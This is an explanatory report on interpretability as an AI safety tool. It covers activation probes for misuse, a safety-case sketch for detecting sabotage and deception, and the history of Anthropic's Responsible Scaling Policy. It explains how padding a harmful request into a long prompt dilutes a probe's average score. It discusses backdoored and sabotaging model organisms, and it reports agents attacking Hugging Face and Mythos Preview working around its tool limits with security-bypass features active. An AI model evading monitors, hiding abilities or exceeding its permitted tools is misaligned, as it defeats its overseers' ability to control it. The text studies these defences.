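Suppose a probe scores every token in a prompt and flags the prompt if the average is above zero. Twenty tokens of a request for malware score 5 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 40 tokens the average is 2, so the probe flags the request. If the user hides the same 20 tokens in a document of 10,000 tokens, the average falls to about −0.99 and the probe misses it. Training on long prompts would help but cost more than ten times as much, so the researchers instead changed how the probe combines its scores. The version they selected uses the highest weighted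 average over any ten neighbouring tokens, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower the result.

They then combined the probe with a language model. The system accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Flash judged 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. A signal from inside the model that took little compute to read had improved a safeguard in a real product, which sparse autoencoders had seldom done.

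The probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their prompts until one gets through. Kramár and colleagues studied only what users send to the model, and only one kind of misuse. The probes help Google decide whether to answer a request, but they do not provide evidence about whether Gemini is aligned.

OpenAI found its feature for toxic characters in an experiment on a version of GPT-4o that the company had altered. It relies on GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought to monitor the model in use.

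Monitoring for harmful requests would not necessarily have caught the attacks by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and others in 2026, because nobody had asked for them and the instructions were harmless. A monitor would have to read the agent's own activations while it worked. Anthropic's training review suggests that this could reveal some warning signs. In one exercise, Mythos Preview could not finish a task in a web browser with the tools it had, so it opened another program and ran commands there. Features for bypassing security and for stealthy investigation were active as it did so. But Anthropic found this afterward in a sample of transcripts, with Claude and human reviewers sorting out the false alarms. To stop an attack in progress, a developer would have to sort out false alarms while the agents were still running.

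## 2023 to 2026: what developers' safety frameworks promise

Anthropic examined the internals of its models before releasing them in 2025 and 2026, but the findings did not decide whether it released them. A developer's *safety framework*, its published policy tying model capabilities to required safeguards, could give such findings more weight. The framework could require the developer to have certain interpretability evidence before releasing a model. It could also set a target date for using interpretability, state an intention to develop it, or allow it as one kind of evidence.

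In 2023, Anthropic suggested in connection with its safety framework that interpretability might become a condition for releasing very capable models. By 2026 it instead had a goal with a target date, which it retired in October.

### A possible condition for release

Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs that it could copy itself and operate without people. Each higher level required stricter safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release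 whenever it could not meet the requirements for the next level.

Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined, but its early guess was that a model at that level might be the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks, might be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down, or might have weights that would massively boost a malicious AI programme. Anthropic expected to need an "affirmative case" that the model would not try to undermine its safeguards. It said progress in interpretability, alignment training and model evaluations would make such a case possible.

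When Anthropic (2023) announced the policy, it wrote that the ASL-4 measures "may require" methods that were still unsolved research problems, such as using interpretability to show from a model's mechanisms that it was unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours. If Anthropic had made this demonstration a requirement, the pause commitment would have prevented it from deploying an ASL-4 model until its researchers had succeeded, however well the model did on behavioural tests.

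Anthropic announced that higher safety levels "may" require methods "such as" interpretability, which left open both whether there would be a requirement and which methods could meet it. In the policy, Anthropic also warned that its guesses about higher levels would probably bear little resemblance to the final version. The announcement is best read as a research intention that might later become a condition, rather than as a promise.

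Amodei made a stronger claim in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, where he said ASL-4 would probably require "a detailed and precise understanding of what is going on inside the model". One commenter welcomed the sentence but wanted Anthropic to explain what would count as an affirmative case, and hoped it would mean more than a developer failing to detect danger.

In Version 1.0, Anthropic made one firm promise about the next level, which was to define its ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

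### A safety case built on features

In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches, written by Roger Grosse, of how a developer might argue that an ASL-4 model was safe to deploy. Grosse followed the UK AI Safety Institute in defining a *safety case* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. One sketch relies on mechanistic interpretability, another on AI control, and the third on analyzing whether training gives the model a reason to become malign. Grosse presented them as hypothetical examples, not Anthropic's policy, and thought none fully succeeded.

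He imagined a developer that could not rule out that its model was able to cause a catastrophe or sabotage the developer's safety work. The model might insert small flaws into code over many tasks. It might behave well, or hide its abilities, until after release. Or it might corrupt the safety checks that the developer used it to run.

In the interpretability sketch, the developer takes these steps:

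1. It trains sparse autoencoders, or something similar, on every layer of the model.
2. It lists concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas, and looks for features that match. A weaker model that cannot carry out sabotage describes the features, and researchers prompt or steer the main model into misbehaving to see which ones become active.
3. It sorts the matching features into those of moderate concern, such as deception, and those of high concern, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan.
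4. It monitors the features whenever the model is in use. A feature of high concern ends the session. If such features become active more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.
5. It tells the model, in some tests, that nobody is monitoring it and, in others, that it is being tested. It steers features related to truth so that the model behaves as if it believed the statement, then checks whether its abilities or its conduct change.

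The developer never uses the features in training, so training does not reward the model for suppressing them. Anthropic later followed the same rule with Claude Mythos Preview, and tried something like step 5 on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The sketch requires less than enumerative safety did, because the features only have to work as detectors. Grosse did not assume that they correctly describe how the model computes its answers, or even that the model reasons in separate features. To test the detectors, the developer builds three models with planted misalignment. At least one feature of concern must be active whenever one of these models misbehaves, and the features must stay inactive in harmless situations. Switching the features off must also stop the misbehaviour, which would show that they help cause it.

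Catching all three models would be weak evidence, as it was in Anthropic's audit of three saboteurs. The developer therefore also runs a repeated game with a red team that knows the detection method but not the particular features. The red team tries to build a model that misbehaves without triggering the detectors, and must explain how training could plausibly have produced it. In Grosse's optimistic version, the developer catches every model the red team builds.

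### How much training data the autoencoder must see

The sketch still depends on the autoencoder having learned the relevant features, and Grosse proposed a way to estimate whether it had. Researchers would measure how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, such as a sleeper agent's response to its trigger. They would also measure how many times an autoencoder must process a pattern before learning a feature for it. These two numbers determine how much of the model's training data the autoencoder must process.

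Suppose an attacker needs 100 documents to plant a backdoor, and the autoencoder must be trained on at least 10 of them. If researchers train it on a random 10% of the data, the chance of including enough of the documents is only about 55%. With 20% of the data, the chance is over 99%. But if the attacker needed only 10 documents, researchers would have to train the autoencoder on all of the data. If the attacker needed only five, even training on all of the data would fail, unless researchers repeated the data or improved the autoencoder.

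Grosse reasoned that an accidental flaw would need more examples than a designed one, so an autoencoder good enough for backdoors should also be good enough for natural flaws. He acknowledged that the measured numbers might make the method impractical. The argument also covers only features that come from the pretraining data, but a model may pick up bad behaviour later in training.

### Telling a harmful plan from a story about one

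Step 4 requires a very low rate of false alarms. If people use a model in 100 million sessions and the developer tolerates five false alarms, the features of high concern can set off a false alarm in at most one session in 20 million. Anthropic could accept far more false alarms when it monitored the training of Mythos Preview, because people and another model sorted through them afterwards, whereas the system in the sketch ends the session at once.

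Grosse doubted that features this precise exist. A feature for intending to carry out a harmful plan would probably activate when the model wrote about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and researchers might not be able to distinguish this from the model considering a plan of its own. Whether a feature is dangerous might depend on the circuit it belongs to, and the developer would then have to monitor circuits instead.

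Goldowsky-Dill asked in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* how anyone would find these features. They must almost never be active in ordinary use, but automated methods for describing a feature need examples of when it is active. The sketch's partial answer is to prompt or steer the model into misbehaving. This gives researchers examples only of misbehaviour they thought to provoke, which may not be the kind the model would produce on its own.

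The test in step 5 has a similar weakness. Steering may produce activations so unusual that the model detects something is wrong or stops behaving normally. Anthropic ran into this problem a year later with Sonnet 4.5.

It is also unclear when the developer has won the game in which a red team builds misaligned models. If the red team succeeds once, and the developer then improves its method and wins every later round, the method may now be reliable, or it may work only on the kinds of model this red team knows how to build. The game could also be unfair to the developer if the red team can plant backdoors that activate only in very specific situations.

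Grosse noted that supervised probes could replace the autoencoder features in a broadly similar argument, and he expected a real safety case to combine several approaches. So interpretability was one optional kind of evidence, even in the document where Anthropic gave it its largest role.

### The promise to define ASL-4

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. Its summary describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The ASLs now referred to sets of safeguards instead of models, and particular capabilities would determine which safeguards Anthropic had to use.

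The policy later committed Anthropic to making an affirmative case about models that pursue misaligned goals once a model reached a certain threshold, which none had yet done. As quoted in an Anthropic post written before the 2026 version, the policy required the case to identify the most immediate risks and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would describe, "as relevant", evidence on the model's capabilities and alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring.

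The affirmative case was a real requirement, but the quoted wording does not mention interpretability. Both white-box findings and behavioural tests could count as evidence on alignment, so Anthropic could have met the requirement without looking inside the model, as long as it found its own argument good enough. It acknowledged that nobody had much experience with such arguments and that it had never prepared a complete one.

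In version 2.1 of its safety framework, on 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level in advance, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in separate levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards.

Few people seem to have noticed the change until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* then reported that the company might have broken one of its earliest promises. Anthropic had changed the commitment before the release, and Obsolete later clarified that the company had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy. Anthropic's page of past versions linked to that copy but did not highlight the change.

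Anthropic had said it might require a mechanistic demonstration of safety at ASL-4. Without a deadline for defining ASL-4, it no longer had to decide by any particular point whether to require one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, still included the pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### Version 3 and the end of the pause commitment

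In February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the world might become less safe. It also stopped specifying safeguards for future levels, which it had found too rigid, and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make.

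According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing safeguards. GovAI's first reaction was rather negative. Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development and deployment if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may end the delay earlier if it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic might also consider pausing in other circumstances.

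Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, and thought some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that under the new policy Anthropic decides "what is a good argument", and that a company can always produce an argument that convinces itself if it needs one badly enough.

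Anthropic provides for some outside scrutiny. It must publish *Risk Reports*, which assess the overall risk from its models, every three to six months. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. But the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the assessment is adequate.

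The new policy mentions interpretability once, in its plans for a model that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. For such a model, Anthropic says it will carry out systematic alignment assessments, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" and testing its auditing methods against deliberate attempts to defeat them. The wording stayed the same through version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026 and still mentions interpretability only once.

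Anthropic thus plans to use interpretability but does not say what the assessments must find before it can release a model. Its recommendations for the industry at the same threshold don't mention interpretability. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody has trained the model, by accident or on purpose, to have dangerous goals, or that the model is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. The evidence should meet very high standards, because a capable model might have manipulated it. Proponents of interpretability have long cited this risk as a reason to look inside models, but Anthropic left the choice of method to each developer.

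### What the roadmap goal required

Version 3.0 also required Anthropic to maintain its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic said it would openly grade itself against the roadmap's public goals, which it described as "not hard commitments". One goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", had a target date of 1 October 2026. The constitution describes the kind of entity Anthropic wants Claude to be and the principles Claude should follow.

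Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of past roadmap entries, preserves the full wording of the goal first set on 19 February. Anthropic would keep its published constitution consistent with the one it used in training, and would check a sample of its training data for conflicts with it. It would also run alignment assessments that used interpretability, test them on intentionally misaligned models, and publish the results. On 10 July, Anthropic clarified when it had to update the published constitution but left the part about interpretability unchanged.

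The detailed text is more demanding than the summary on the roadmap. Anthropic said it would aim to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". A developer could run an autoencoder on every model and still fall short of this aim if the autoencoder only confirmed what conversations with the model had already shown. Nanda's case for a second signal also depends on interpretability adding information that behavioral methods don't provide.

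Anthropic also planned to audit any model before public release if it was significantly more capable than those in its previous Risk Report. These audits had to include interpretability, so the plan came closer than anything in the policy itself to requiring an interpretability check before release, though it did not require the model to pass. For models used only inside the company, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow temporary use before the audit finished, and Anthropic expected this to be the usual practice.

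Anthropic was highly confident that it would achieve the parts of this goal that did not involve interpretability, and moderately confident about the parts that did. It warned that there might not be enough time to apply interpretability to a new model before release. It had run only a few limited exercises to test its alignment arguments, and thought thorough testing would require more.

### The retirement of the goal

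On 19 October 2026, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic reported its progress and retired the goal "in its current form".

| Part of the goal | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Keep the published constitution up to date | Done, and it will continue |
| Check a sample of training data against the constitution | It ran the check, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely |
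| Use interpretability in alignment assessments | Interpretability has become an important part of the method, with evidence in all recent system cards |
| Learn something from interpretability that behavioural tests don't show | Not addressed |
| Test its alignment arguments thoroughly | It tested them on model organisms, but less extensively than it had intended |

Steering Sonnet 4.5 had revealed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had not, so Anthropic could have claimed some success on the part of the goal it did not address. But a few such cases do not show how much interpretability adds across a whole assessment. The goal set no standard for how much it should add, so neither Anthropic nor an outsider could say definitely whether the company had met the goal.

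Another roadmap goal had a clearer standard. Anthropic had aimed to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It compared an automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions for each of three generations of safeguards. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. Anthropic declared this goal complete more than two months before the deadline, on the same day it retired the alignment goal.

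Anthropic could run a comparable test of interpretability by auditing models with and without white-box tools, as AuditBench did for smaller models. This would take more work on a new commercial model, because someone would first have to train misaligned versions of it that could hide their misalignment.

The shortfall in testing is more serious than the abandoned check of training data. Anthropic had a reason to stop the check, which had found nothing new, and repeating it on another sample gave the same result. It gave no comparable reason for doing less testing than it had planned. Without thorough tests, nobody knows how often its assessments would miss a misaligned model, so a good result in a system card is harder to interpret.

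Anthropic says on the roadmap that it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". It says it retired this goal because it wants time to consider which goals are most effective for alignment. That may be the real reason, and a badly chosen goal can waste effort. But Anthropic had also fallen short of part of the goal, and it removed the goal after the deadline without replacing it. The aim covers only changes made because of a failure to execute, and Anthropic judges its own reasons, so the aim does not rule this out.

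Anthropic had changed other goals earlier in the year. In May it moved the deadline for part of a security project from 15 May to 30 September, saying that it had moved people to more urgent security work. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved that part. For the alignment goal it retired, it has promised only to publish more about its thinking, with no date. On the day it retired that goal, it added two policy goals. By 15 December it would propose how governments can support independent evaluators, and by 15 January 2027 it would publish a framework for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it had decided not to.

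The only specific alignment promise left on Anthropic's roadmap is to update the published constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Anthropic also still expects to be "consistently implementing systematic alignment audits" by the time its models can automate research, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. It does not say in the roadmap that these audits will use interpretability.

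The sentence about interpretability in version 3.4 of the policy is also weaker than it looks, because Anthropic explains in a footnote that its list of company plans only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The detailed commitment to use interpretability in alignment assessments had been in the roadmap goal. The policy requires Anthropic's Risk Reports to address changes to the roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet, so Anthropic will have to return to the subject in the next report.
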